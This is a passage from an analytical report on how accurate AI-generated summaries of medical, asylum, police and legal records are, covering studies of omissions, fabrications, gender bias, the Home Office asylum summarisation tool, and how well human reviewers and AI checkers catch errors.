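In 2024 the AI company Mendel examined 50 patient summaries by GPT-4o. Its researchers found 327 inconsistencies about medical events, 114 cases of incorrect reasoning and three errors in the order of events, or nearly nine problems per summary (MedCity News, 2024). Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had fewer, but its summaries were shorter and less comprehensive. A strict count can make almost any tool look bad, but some of these errors were clearly dangerous. A Mendel co-founder told MDedge that some summaries listed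 "no known drug allergies" for patients with drug allergies.

Changes to the instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. When Asgari and colleagues gave their system a more detailed prompt, major omissions across the 25 consultations fell from 24 to 10, and major fabrications fell from four to one. But when they had the model list the facts in the transcript before writing the note, it made 47 major omissions and 25 major fabrications. At Stanford, by contrast, dividing the work into stages helped. A change that seems sensible can make the results worse, so a supplier should test again whenever it changes the prompt. Several members of Asgari's team worked for the company Tortus AI and were testing their own system, which is a reason for others to repeat the experiment.

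### Summaries of men's and women's records

Summaries can be accurate in every sentence and still treat people unequally. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested for this using a London council's records, in which social workers had written short accounts of the needs of 617 older people. Rickman made a second version of each account, changing only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith" and "she" became "he". He left out any account that would not make sense after the change, such as one that mentioned a mastectomy.

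Four models then summarised both versions. The test follows counterfactual fairness, under which a system is fair to a person if its output would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group and nothing else had changed. Since the two versions contained the same facts, any consistent difference between the summaries had to come from the model.

Llama 3's summaries of men's and women's records showed no significant differences, but Google's Gemma's did. Gemma's summaries of men's records contained about 5% more words about physical health and 8% more about mental health than its summaries of women's records. They also described men's problems more directly. Gemma described one man as having "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", but described a woman with an otherwise identical record as having "subsequent health complications". It used the word "disabled" 19 times,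 and 18 of those were about men.

Rickman also searched the summaries for diagnoses that did not appear in the originals and found only 18 in more than 29,000. The difference between men and women therefore came mainly from what Gemma left out of the women's summaries, rather than from invented problems in the men's.

Councils provide care according to need, so a summary that plays down a woman's illnesses could lead to her getting less help. Rickman did not test whether social workers would decide differently after reading the two versions. He also used short accounts, of no more than 500 words, and small 2024 versions of Llama 3 and Gemma. His results show that this kind of bias can happen, but a council would have to test its own tool to know whether it has the same bias.

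The contrast between the two models is encouraging. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* concludes from it that the bias is not inherent to the technology, and that choosing a model is therefore itself a clinical decision.

Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to detect this kind of gender bias. The physicians at Davis reported bias in only four of 356 notes, and those in San Diego mentioned it once, when a summary left out a woman's severe premenstrual symptoms although her doctors had changed her medication for them. But each physician saw one summary of one patient. "Health complications" is a fair description of delirium and a chest infection, and a physician could recognise it as biased only by comparing it with the summary a man with the same record would have received.

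### What the studies agree on, and what none of them measured

Omissions are more common than fabrications in nearly every study that counted both. Serious errors are uncommon, and doctors make them too. The studies agree less about overall quality. Most found AI and human summaries close in quality, but in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an older study, reviewers rated the AI notes lower on every measure, including safety (4.06 out of 5 against 4.50). *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* found that AI summaries were less correct than human ones and worse at conveying what mattered to the patient. That weakness would be a greater concern in a summary of someone's end-of-life wishes than in a list of blood tests.

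All of this evidence comes from models that have since been replaced by better ones. The newest model in the main studies is Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 2025, and there seem to be no published tests of how the leading models of late 2026 perform on patient records. Newer models should make fewer errors caused by cut-off text or clumsy workarounds. It is harder to predict how much omissions will fall, because they also depend on how long the summary is and what its reader needs.

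Researchers have also tended to leave long and complicated hospital stays out of their tests. The San Francisco study included stays of up to six days, the New York study up to eight, and the Stanford test on past patients up to 14. Yet April Liang, a Stanford physician who worked on the pilot, found the drafts most helpful for complex patients with long stays whom she met shortly before they went home. One draft drew her attention to a patient's anaemia, which had little to do with the stay but was something the family doctor needed to know about.

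None of these studies followed patients to find out whether AI summaries led to missed scans, wrong prescriptions or return visits to hospital. The harm scores are physicians' estimates of how an error might affect a patient. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of 30 studies by Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, found that only one analysed risks to patient safety and only two tested a system on data from another institution, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*.

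These comparisons also leave Kohane's question, "compared with what?", unanswered for a doctor who has five minutes to look through an unfamiliar chart. The human summaries in them came from people who had treated the patient or read the whole record. The British doctors took a median of seven minutes to read ten invented consultations before they began to write. Most of the evidence is about drafts that a physician who knows the patient can correct, and much less of it is about summaries for a doctor who has never met the patient and may not open the chart.

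## What trials in asylum, policing and law have found

Only a few trials outside medicine provide evidence. The Home Office has published results from one pilot of its asylum interview tool, two academics have evaluated a police tool that drafts witness statements, and a few tests cover legal documents. The Home Office pilot deserves the closest attention because every asylum caseworker now has the tool.

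### The Home Office pilot

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot of a tool that summarises interview transcripts, which can run to 50 pages or more. Two decision-making units took part because they were available. The pilot had two eight-week phases, the first in May and June 2024 and the second in September and October. In the first phase, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In the second, 45 used it and 15 did not.

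The caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it, or about three per person in each phase. Reviewing a transcript took 23 minutes (32%) less on average with a summary, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. Quality checkers passed a similar share of decisions in both groups and blamed none of the failures on the tool.

Of the 26 people who answered a survey, 77% said the summary helped them understand a case quickly and 65% wanted to keep using the tool, but only 42% thought it gave them the right amount of information. Six caseworkers (23%) were not fully confident in the summaries' content. Because the sample was so small, the true share among all users could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 42%. Only six people answered the survey after the second phase, and the Home Office left out their replies.

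Technical specialists, who check caseworkers' decisions and advise on them, read every summary before caseworkers saw any and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot's results therefore do not show what happens when caseworkers receive unchecked summaries.

This screening makes the time saving hard to interpret, because the 23 minutes include only the caseworkers' time. If a specialist had needed 20 minutes to compare each summary with its transcript, the Home Office would have saved three minutes per case.

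The screening may also have made the two groups unequal. When a specialist rejected a summary, the case left the pilot and a caseworker handled it in the usual way, but the comparison group kept all its cases. If the tool failed more often on long or confusing interviews, the test group would have lost some of its slowest cases and looked faster even if the summaries had saved no time. As Open Rights Group points out, nobody outside the Home Office knows whether the rejected summaries came from more complex cases.

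The caseworkers also reported their own times, so they may have overestimated the saving, as the Stanford physicians did.

### Where did the 23 minutes come from?

The Home Office requires caseworkers to read all the evidence before they decide a claim. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, argues that this requirement contradicts the use of AI summaries to save time. The pilot measured time spent reviewing transcripts, so in Illingworth's view the tool can save time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead of the transcript.

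A more innocent explanation for some of the saving is that many caseworkers have already heard the applicant's story in person. The Home Office wanted the tool to help caseworkers refamiliarise themselves with a case. The independent inspector of borders and immigration surveyed 252 decision-makers in July 2025 for *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026) and found that 73% always or often worked under an "interview-decide" model, in which the person who conducts an interview also decides the claim. A caseworker who did the interview last week may need only a reminder and a quick look at certain passages, while one who has never met the applicant needs to read much more.

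The pilot's published results do not separate these two situations. They also do not show how many pages caseworkers opened or how long they spent on each, which a computer log could have recorded.

Some caseworkers told the Home Office they saved very little time because the summaries gave no references to the transcript. A caseworker who doubted a statement had to search up to 50 pages for its source. The designers had left references out to keep the pilot technically simple, and said they could reconsider later.

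### Did decisions get worse?

The Home Office concluded that the tool "did not impact on decision quality", but its evidence shows only that a small check did not detect any effect. The checkers reviewed a sample of the 429 logged cases, and the Home Office did not publish the sample's size. Even if they had reviewed all 429, a gap in pass rates of up to 11 percentage points between the groups could easily have been due to chance, assuming about half the decisions in each group were good enough to pass.

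The checkers recorded their scores in a system called Calibre. Tuckett used its data to calculate that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, but the Home Office's figure for the same period was 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two. Senior caseworkers also check the quality assessments made by technical specialists, the group of staff who screened the pilot's summaries. In the year from April 2024, which includes the pilot, the senior caseworkers rated only 28% of the specialists' assessments of decisions as satisfactory. Comparing a summary with a transcript is probably easier than judging a whole decision, but the low rating is still a reason to doubt that the specialists caught every bad summary.

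Calibre's scores for that year also show that decision quality was already poor, and it would have stayed poor if AI summaries had no effect on it. Checkers rated 51% of sampled decisions satisfactory and put 7% in the lowest category, which includes decisions that are probably wrong.

The pilot was also too small to show whether the tool affected some groups of applicants more than others. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality and acknowledged that it could not fully test other nationalities. This matters because translation, dialect and trauma can make a transcript harder to summarise, and the applicants most affected may come from countries with few cases in the sample.

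### From the pilot to live use

Most of the apparent conflict between 2026 statements about whether the tool is in use comes from their dates. On 20 April the asylum minister, Norris (2026), in *Asylum*, told Parliament that the tool had "not yet been rolled out operationally". Eight days later, Norris said in another answer that it had become operational on 27 April, so campaigners who describe it as live since April are right. Use before then seems to have been rare, since only six of the 252 decision-makers in Tuckett's survey had tried it. In the same survey, 38 had used AI tools other than the two designed for asylum work, and inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters.

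Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October, draws on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. It reports that the tool runs on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and that Home Office specialists no longer read every summary before a caseworker sees it. They check a sample instead, and between April and July they checked 203 summaries.

Of these, 139 passed the first check and 45 (22%) failed, according to Illingworth. Reviewers presumably had doubts about the other 19, because summaries that fail or that a reviewer flags go to a second check. Specialists gave 56 summaries this second check and failed 30. If the second check is right, the failure rate is about 15% rather than 22%. Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9%.

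The rates are not strictly comparable, because the specialists may have applied different standards. The Home Office's marking form has five criteria, and a summary fails if it is not useful for orienting a caseworker or if it scores 2 or below for consistency with the facts. Another criterion, relevance, covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview. Illingworth objects that a low relevance score cannot make a summary fail. A specialist could still reject a summary with a serious omission as not useful, but might pass one that reads well and lacks a single decisive fact. In the pilot, by contrast, missing information was an explicit reason for removal.

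Open Rights Group emphasises that the specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries, but this figure depends on an estimate of about 70,000 cases in four months, which looks too high. Tuckett reports that the queue for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 by November 2025, and the Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool has written. The percentage also matters less than it seems if the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, because their 22% is then probably within six percentage points of the true first-check failure rate, however many summaries there were.

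The more serious problem is that faulty summaries outside the sample now reach caseworkers. In the pilot, a specialist stopped each summary that seemed faulty. At a failure rate of 15%, every 10,000 summaries would include 1,500 that a specialist would have rejected.

The Home Office relies on other safeguards to catch faulty summaries. Norris told Parliament that regular quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered all the documents in a claim. Those checks assess the caseworker's decision, not the summary. Caseworkers can also report bad summaries to a dedicated inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the failure rate in the sample is close to typical, caseworkers either missed most of the faulty summaries or did not report them.

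*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) adds that caseworkers do not have to check the AI's output against the original material. This is consistent with what the minister said, because caseworkers can be required to read the transcript without having to compare it with the summary. It remains unclear whether they will notice errors in the summary if they don't compare the two. Applicants cannot help to catch these errors because the Home Office does not tell them that the summary exists.

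National figures do not show the promised gain in speed. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the group's finding that monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time between interview and decision rose by 29%. It would be unfair to blame the tool, because the asylum service was losing over 40% of its decision-makers a year when Tuckett inspected it, and many other things could have changed as well. But the figures make it harder for ministers to present the 23 minutes saved per transcript as a benefit to people waiting for a decision.

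### Police statements and reports

Hertfordshire Constabulary has tested AI on witness statements, which are even more sensitive than interview summaries. The tool, ADA, drafts statements in the form that courts use from the audio of video calls with victims of domestic abuse. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* reports that the first version's statements contained fabrications and were less readable on average than those written by officers.

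Calder and colleagues quote one example in which the tool wrote that "she is a woman of average height and brown hair", although nobody in the interview had described the woman. An officer could easily overlook such a bland sentence, but it could be the most important line in the statement if the case depends on identification.

The evaluation compared the tool's statements with officers' statements from different interviews, so some differences may come from the interviews themselves. It also relied on interviews with users and others involved. It is useful evidence that such errors occur, but not a good measure of how often.

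Correcting a fabrication does not always remove its effects. A hospital can simply delete an invented appointment from a draft. In England and Wales, however, police should list an earlier draft of a witness statement among the unused material in the case, as Calder and colleagues explain. If an AI draft contained a description that the witness never gave, the defence could use the correction to suggest that her story had shifted, which would damage her credibility even though she had been consistent.

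Hertfordshire officers had to disclose every version of the transcript and statement that the tool produced, which made more work for the disclosure officer and for prosecutors. A trial that measured only how fast officers wrote statements would not count this extra work.

Asking the witness to check the draft is an obvious safeguard, but it could change what the witness remembers, a risk that medicine mostly avoids. In *Should AI be helping police with their inquiries?*, Milne describes the "misinformation effect", in which people who encounter false details after an event later remember it differently. Psychologists have confirmed this effect many times. If a draft wrongly says that a victim's attacker had brown hair, she might correct it, or she might start to remember brown hair. No published result from the Hertfordshire trial shows which is more likely with AI drafts.

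Calder and colleagues catalogue 17 risks of this kind and illustrate them with 42 examples. They based the examples on the legal process in England and Wales and did not run experiments, so the catalogue cannot show how common any of the problems are. Its value is in identifying errors that a general accuracy test would overlook:

- A model's safety filters may remove or soften swearing. The exact words can matter legally, for instance when they help to establish an assault.
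- Two officers' accounts of the same incident may come out nearly identical after AI has rewritten them, which lets the defence suggest that the officers colluded.
- A summary may flatten a victim's emotional tone.
- Local slang for people, drugs or places may disappear from an intelligence summary or acquire a different meaning.

They also give an example where an omission does little harm. If police have more video than anyone could watch in time, a search tool that finds only some of the clips showing a person on a bicycle is better than no search. This is Kohane's question again, and here the answer favours using the tool. That answer does not apply to a witness interview, because an officer can play the recording back.

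In 2025 officials banned fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match, partly because of inaccurate police intelligence. The chief constable of West Midlands Police later told Parliament that false information about a match against West Ham had come from Microsoft's Copilot. Senior officers had believed it came from a Google search. Copilot was answering a query, not summarising a file, so the case is not direct evidence about summaries, but it shows that an AI error can reach senior officers without their knowing that AI produced it.

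Adoption has continued to outpace testing. Ogbonna, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evaluation*, expect a new national centre, Police.AI, to speed up the spread of language models through British forces. But VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements* reports that the centre told some forces to stop using commercial tools that draft court statements and disclosure documents until they had properly assessed them. One official involved said that such technology should in effect be reliable "beyond reasonable doubt". That standard is demanding, but it has no number or test attached, so a force would not know when a tool had met it.

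### Do police save time?

Police leaders mainly hope to save officers' time. The *2024-2025 Police STAR Fund project outcomes* describes a tool for preparing case files. Its researchers estimate that, after further development, the tool could halve the time officers spend on this work. They have tried it in a second force but have not yet confirmed the saving in everyday use.

A randomised trial in a medium-sized US police department, published in 2024 by the criminologist Ian Adams and colleagues, gives some reason for caution. Some officers used software that drafts reports from body-camera recordings. Across 85 officers and 755 reports, the software made no significant difference to how long a report took to write. Officers still have to read a draft, correct it and add what the camera missed, which may use up the time they save on typing. The trial measured speed, not accuracy, and newer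 software may do better. But its design was far stronger than the Home Office pilot's because it assigned the software at random.

Few forces could run such a trial alone. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that more than 18,000 American police agencies each have to make their own decisions about AI, but lack the expertise and money to assess the products. It proposes that the Justice Department's research arm evaluate the products for all of them. This seems sensible, since agencies that buy the same product would not each have to repeat the same test.

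### Tests on legal documents

Published judgments are the easiest legal texts to test summaries on, because anyone can read them and some come with an official summary. For a project called CaseSumm, researchers at the University of Chicago collected about 25,000 US Supreme Court opinions and the court's official summaries of them. A small model, Mistral 7B, beat larger models on most automatic scores, but legal experts found fabrications in its summaries and rated GPT-4's as clearer. A court that chose a tool by its automatic scores could therefore pick the worse one.

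In February 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared several commercial legal products with lawyers. The products generally scored higher than the lawyers at summarising documents and answering questions about transcripts. On chronologies, which Justice Lee would like software to prepare for his court, the best product only matched the lawyers. Companies could choose which tasks to enter, so the results may overstate how well the products perform.

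In early 2024 the Australian Securities and Investments Commission, the country's corporate regulator, had Meta's Llama 2 summarise five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors gave the model's summaries 47% of the available marks and those written by staff 81%. The sample was small and much better models have since replaced Llama 2, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

A tool's success in summarising judgments is also weak evidence of how well it would summarise a case file. The judge who wrote the judgment has already sorted through the evidence, decided which facts matter and put them in order. Nobody has done this for the fictional Mr K's bail file, where the hospital letter on page 212 looks no more important than the pages around it. If the judge in his case relied on the letter, a summary of the judgment would probably mention it, but a summary of the file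 might leave it out.

Summaries of case files are also harder to evaluate. Calder and colleagues note that there is no agreed correct answer to compare a summary with, and no consensus on how to test language models in policing. The problem is worse for contested cases than for hospital records, because the prosecution and the defence would disagree about which facts a summary must contain. One solution would be to adapt the method Stanford used for discharge summaries. A prosecutor and a defence lawyer could each list the facts they consider essential before seeing the AI summary, and researchers could then count how many from each list it included. This would show how much the tool omits and whether it favours one side.

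Illingworth reports that the courts service and the Crown Prosecution Service have both put summarising tools on the British government's public register of algorithms, while the Home Office has not yet registered its asylum tool. The register helps people find out that a tool exists, but not how often it leaves something out.

### What medicine has that these fields lack

Unlike the San Francisco hospital study, the asylum and police trials did not include a blind comparison of AI and human accounts of the same record, or count omissions and fabrications separately. The Home Office has published the rate at which summaries were rejected, but no breakdown by type of error and no example of an error in a rejected summary.

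It also hasn't measured how much caseworkers miss when they read transcripts unaided. Tuckett's findings suggest they could miss a lot. Inspectors examined 102 asylum cases and found poor recording and assessment of relevant facts. In a separate exercise, senior Home Office staff reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum and found too little evidence for a decision in 37 of them. A tired new recruit with a productivity target might overlook more than GPT-4o does. That would be a strong argument for the tool, but nobody has tested whether it is true.

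The inspectors also found interviews in which caseworkers asked applicants to limit their answers or failed to explore important facts. Between October 2024 and June 2025, nearly 18% of completed interviews had to be followed by another, and in one month up to three-quarters of these repeats were due to poor practice in the first interview. Because a summary cannot supply facts that the interview did not bring out, better interviews might improve decisions more than better summaries would.

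Asylum and criminal cases have one advantage over medicine for studying errors, because people who lose can appeal, and their lawyers have every reason to search the record for something the decision-maker overlooked. The Home Office has made little use of this advantage. It reviews some refusals before the appeal hearing, and 74% of those it withdrew at that stage in 2024 had been wrong or partly flawed. But after a change of computer system, it could not give its decision-making units data on how appeals ended.

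Those appeals could be used for a much better test than the 2024 pilot. Researchers could collect a few hundred closed claims in which a tribunal found that the original refusal had missed an important fact in the interview. They would run the transcripts through the tool, have caseworkers summarise the same transcripts under normal time pressure, and count how often the tool's summaries and the caseworkers' summaries included the fact the refusal had missed. Nobody's claim would depend on the results, and the Home Office already has the transcripts.

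## Whether human review catches the errors

Hospitals, courts and the Home Office all defend AI summaries by saying that a person will check them. In the few experiments that measured such checks, reviewers often missed half the errors or more. How many errors they catch depends heavily on what they compare the summary with, because some ways of checking rarely reveal omissions.

### Four kinds of human review

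The fictional Mrs A's family doctor could check an AI summary of her hospital stay in four ways:

- Read the summary alone. The doctor may catch an implausible statement, such as a discharge date before the admission date, but not a plausible error or an omission.
- Spot-check a few statements. If one statement in 20 is a fabrication or distortion, looking up five at random will find it a quarter of the time. The doctor will find an omission only by luck.
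- Check every statement against the source record. This should catch nearly all fabrications and distortions. It may also reveal a missing lung nodule, which is in the same X-ray report as the pneumonia, but not a missing penicillin reaction recorded on a page that the summary never draws on.
- Read the whole record first. Only this gives the doctor a good chance of catching all three types of error, and it still depends on attention and memory. A doctor who starts with the summary may look in the record mainly for what the summary mentions.

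An organisation that promises "human review" could mean several different things. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, Stoiacovici, Tănase and colleagues (2026) surveyed staff at a large Romanian hospital, 56 of whom used tools such as ChatGPT at least weekly to write or summarise clinical documents. These users said they checked an average of 70% of the outputs line by line. People tend to overstate how carefully they work, and a line-by-line check may mean only rereading the draft. Even so, 64% of these users had come across an error that could have affected a patient's care.

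Computer logs are less reassuring. In the trial at Davis of software that drafts notes from clinic visits, Taylor and colleagues found that physicians left 15% of the 960 notes with editing data unchanged. The physicians may have read those notes and seen nothing to correct, since they found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they formally rated. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Some of that gap must reflect writing style, and some probably reflects how closely they read the drafts.

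### How many errors reviewers find

The most detailed test comes from Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*. Three clinicians carried out 75 reviews of AI summaries of consultations and hospital stays. Each time, they read the source record and the summary, marked any important material the summary had left out, and edited the summary. In the 38 reviews they did without help from software, they marked 50% of the omissions and removed or rewrote 47% of the fabricated sentences.

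The clinicians worked under favourable conditions. They had the full source, knew they were looking for errors, and spent about 11 minutes on each review. Even so, one found only 20% of the omissions unaided, while the other two found 63% and 70%. If a hospital relies on a single reviewer, the share of omissions caught may depend heavily on who that reviewer is.

The 50% figure needs care because GPT-5 drew up the list of omissions. Only 15% of the sentences that the unaided clinicians marked as missing were on that list, so their criteria for what a summary should contain were quite different from GPT-5's. They may have left some of the listed omissions unmarked because they thought them unimportant. The three clinicians were also among the paper's authors.

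*CARE* used errors that the summarising model had made itself. Planting errors instead lets an experimenter know exactly what reviewers should find. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. Messages differ from summaries, so this result is only a rough guide. They also cite a test in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports. Individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92%, with an average of 62%. Missing words are easier to notice than missing diagnoses, because they often make a sentence read oddly, whereas a summary that omits a diagnosis still reads well.

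Fabrications also remained after the junior doctors edited the summaries in the New York trial. *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (Subramanian and Rosner, 2025), a commentary on the trial, suggests that ten minutes with an unfamiliar patient's chart may be too little time to detect subtle errors. It also raises the possibility that AI drafts lead doctors to make more errors than they would on their own.

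Nobody seems to have planted errors in AI summaries of legal records and counted how many lawyers or judges caught. The nearest evidence is about citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) reports more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations, with the number growing each year. We can't calculate a catch rate from this, because we don't know how many such errors people caught before filing. But an invented case is one of the easiest errors to check, since anyone with a legal database can look it up, and it is much harder to notice that a summary has left out a page of a bail file.

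### Trust, time pressure and rare errors

Experiments on other tasks show that a machine's answer can strongly influence an expert. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing a rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

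Time pressure seems to make the mistakes people make by following wrong AI advice worse, but not more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged tissue samples first alone, then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), they abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 they replaced a wrong judgment with the AI's correct one. The 7% rate was about the same with and without time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth when they were hurried. The 7% rate understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those where the advice was right.

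Summaries of long records are a particular problem because people rely on AI more when its output is harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took a little extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI.

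*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had used paid online workers, who had little reason to take care over tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Where professionals did tasks that matched their real work, the bias was much weaker or absent, which is a good reason not to assume that doctors will behave like paid online workers. But radiologists in the mammogram experiment were doing a task close to their own work, and the effect was still large.

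Researchers know much less about what happens after months of use. If 2% of summaries had a material error (an assumed figure), a doctor who read ten a day would see about one faulty summary per working week. If the doctor missed it, nothing would reveal the mistake. The tool would seem to have made no errors that week, and the doctor might naturally check less the following month. Subramanian and Rosner call for long studies at several hospitals to find out whether such complacency develops.

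In the Romanian survey, users who trusted the tools more checked a smaller share of the outputs, which is consistent with the worry. The survey can't show whether trust led them to check less, because people who check less will also find fewer errors and so have less reason to distrust a tool.

### Links, highlights and AI checkers

Epic's tool gained links from each statement to its source passage during the New York project. There seems to be no experiment measuring how many more errors reviewers catch with such links. The links can't point to material the summary omits, and they could make a summary look more trustworthy than it is. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that showing people the reasons for an AI's answer does not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increases their trust in wrong answers.

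Highlighting can direct attention to omissions as well. In the other 37 reviews in *CARE*, software highlighted sentences in the summary that might be unsupported and sentences in the source that might be missing from it:

| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions that the clinician marked or the software highlighted | 50% | 79% |
| Omissions that the clinician marked | 50% | 60% |
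| Fabricated sentences that the clinician removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Average time per review | 11.4 minutes | 11.3 minutes |

The rise to 79% is less impressive than it looks, because the figure includes every omission the software highlighted, even those the clinician took no notice of. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by ten percentage points, which could be due to chance. They corrected fabricated sentences about as often whether or not the software had highlighted them. After editing, the omission rate fell by about 12 percentage points in both groups, so the highlights did not clearly improve the finished summaries.

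Highlighting is also least useful where reviewers need it most. To meet their target for omissions in hospital records, Bedi and colleagues had to highlight 62% to 66% of the source sentences, so a doctor would still have to read nearly two-thirds of the record.

A short list of likely omissions is more practical. Lin and colleagues had two clinicians judge the ten most likely omissions that their trained model found in each of 25 summaries. Both clinicians agreed that at least one of the ten was a real omission in 24 of the summaries, compared with only 12 for a checker built on an ordinary language model. On average, at least one clinician accepted 5.6 of the trained model's ten suggestions but both accepted only 2.8, which is another sign of how much competent readers disagree about what a summary needs.

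False alarms are a serious problem for AI checkers. Fox and colleagues ran their checkers on real notes from three commercial products. Of these notes, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no known error. The more sensitive checker flagged 85% of the faulty notes, but also 44% of the others. A more cautious one flagged 52% of the faulty notes and 22% of the others. Some of the false alarms may have been omissions that nobody had found, but a doctor who sees warnings on almost half of the apparently sound notes may soon stop opening them.

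AI checkers of legal text also raise many false alarms. GPT-5 found 84% of the citation errors that Liu and colleagues planted in excerpts from legal briefs, but its combined score for finding errors and avoiding false alarms was only 55%, which implies that about six in ten of its warnings were wrong. Someone with a subscription to a legal database can check a citation warning in a minute or two, but people without one may be unable to check it at all.

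AI checkers still seem worth using alongside a person. In *CARE*, the software highlighted 57% of all the omissions and the clinicians marked another 22%, about half of what the software had missed. That benefit would disappear if reviewers assumed that a summary without warnings was complete.

### How many faulty summaries get through

A simple formula combines the tool's accuracy with the reviewers' vigilance. If a share *e* of summaries has a material error, and reviewers catch and correct a share *c* of the faulty ones, the share that remains faulty is:

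*e* × (1 − *c*)

If *e* is 25% and *c* is 60%, then of 1,000 summaries, 250 start with a material error, reviewers correct 150, and the other 100 get through. The 25% is the share of Stanford drafts in which physicians reported an omission. It is probably too high for material errors, because many of those omissions were minor. The 60% is a fairly generous assumption, given the experiments above.

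This table shows the number of faulty summaries left out of 1,000 under different assumptions:

| Share of faulty summaries that reviewers correct (assumed) | If 25% start out faulty | If 10% start out faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 250 | 100 |
| 30% | 175 | 70 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 |
| 90% | 25 | 10 |

A better tool might make reviewers less careful, but the table suggests that it would usually still be worth having. If improvements cut the share of faulty summaries from 25% to 10% and reviewers stopped checking in response, 100 faulty summaries would get through, the same number as when reviewers corrected 60% of the worse tool's errors. Any checking would lower that number.

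The catch rate also depends on the kind of review. Suppose 200 of the 250 faulty summaries have an omission and the other 50 have a fabrication. Reviewers who check every statement against its source might catch 90% of the fabrications but only 10% of the omissions. They would correct 45 summaries with fabrications and 20 with omissions, or 26% of the total, and miss the other 185. An organisation could therefore truthfully report that its staff verify every sentence, even though they miss most of the material errors.

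Human-written summaries contain errors too. In the British comparison by Shemtob and colleagues, for example, one of the doctors' summaries had a significant omission. If 12% of human-written summaries had a material error (another assumed figure), 120 in 1,000 would be faulty. AI summaries with a 25% error rate before review would do better only if reviewers corrected more than 52% of the faulty ones. But that comparison assumes that only the AI summaries are reviewed. If reviewers also corrected 60% of the faulty human summaries, only 48 would remain. A hospital that can afford to review AI summaries should ask how much the same reviewers could improve its doctors' summaries.

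### When checking uses up the time saved

More thorough checks catch more errors but take longer. Assume that a record takes 30 minutes to read, that its summary takes five, and that looking up each of the summary's 20 statements takes one minute. The four kinds of review then compare as follows with reading the record and having no summary:

- Reading the summary alone takes 5 minutes and saves 25.
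- Spot-checking five statements takes 10 minutes in all and saves 20.
- Checking every statement takes 25 minutes and saves 5.
- Reading the whole record and then the summary takes 35 minutes and costs 5.

If checking a summary takes as long as the summary saves, the reader gains no time. In this example, the only review method that reliably reveals omissions makes the reader slower than having no summary. Source links could shorten the third method considerably, perhaps to 20 seconds a statement, but would not shorten the fourth.

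*CARE* gives some idea of how long review takes. Without highlights, its clinicians took about 8.4 seconds per source sentence, including editing. Bedi and colleagues used another set of hospital records, which averaged 359 sentences each. At the same pace, reviewing a summary of one of these records would take about 50 minutes.

Reviewing AI text can add to health workers' workload, as tools that draft replies to patients have already shown. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports, from an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians, that editing AI drafts may take longer than writing the replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found from computer logs that 75 health workers in New York used only 19% of the drafts. The software wrote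 a draft for every message, even though 80% of the messages never got a reply, so staff had extra text to review for no benefit. A hospital that automatically summarises every chart could also give staff text to review that they don't need.

Checking a summary adds less time when the reviewer has to read the record anyway. For an English judge, the summary adds only five minutes in this example. Checking also takes less time when the reviewer already knows most of what is in the record.

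### Reviewers who know the patient

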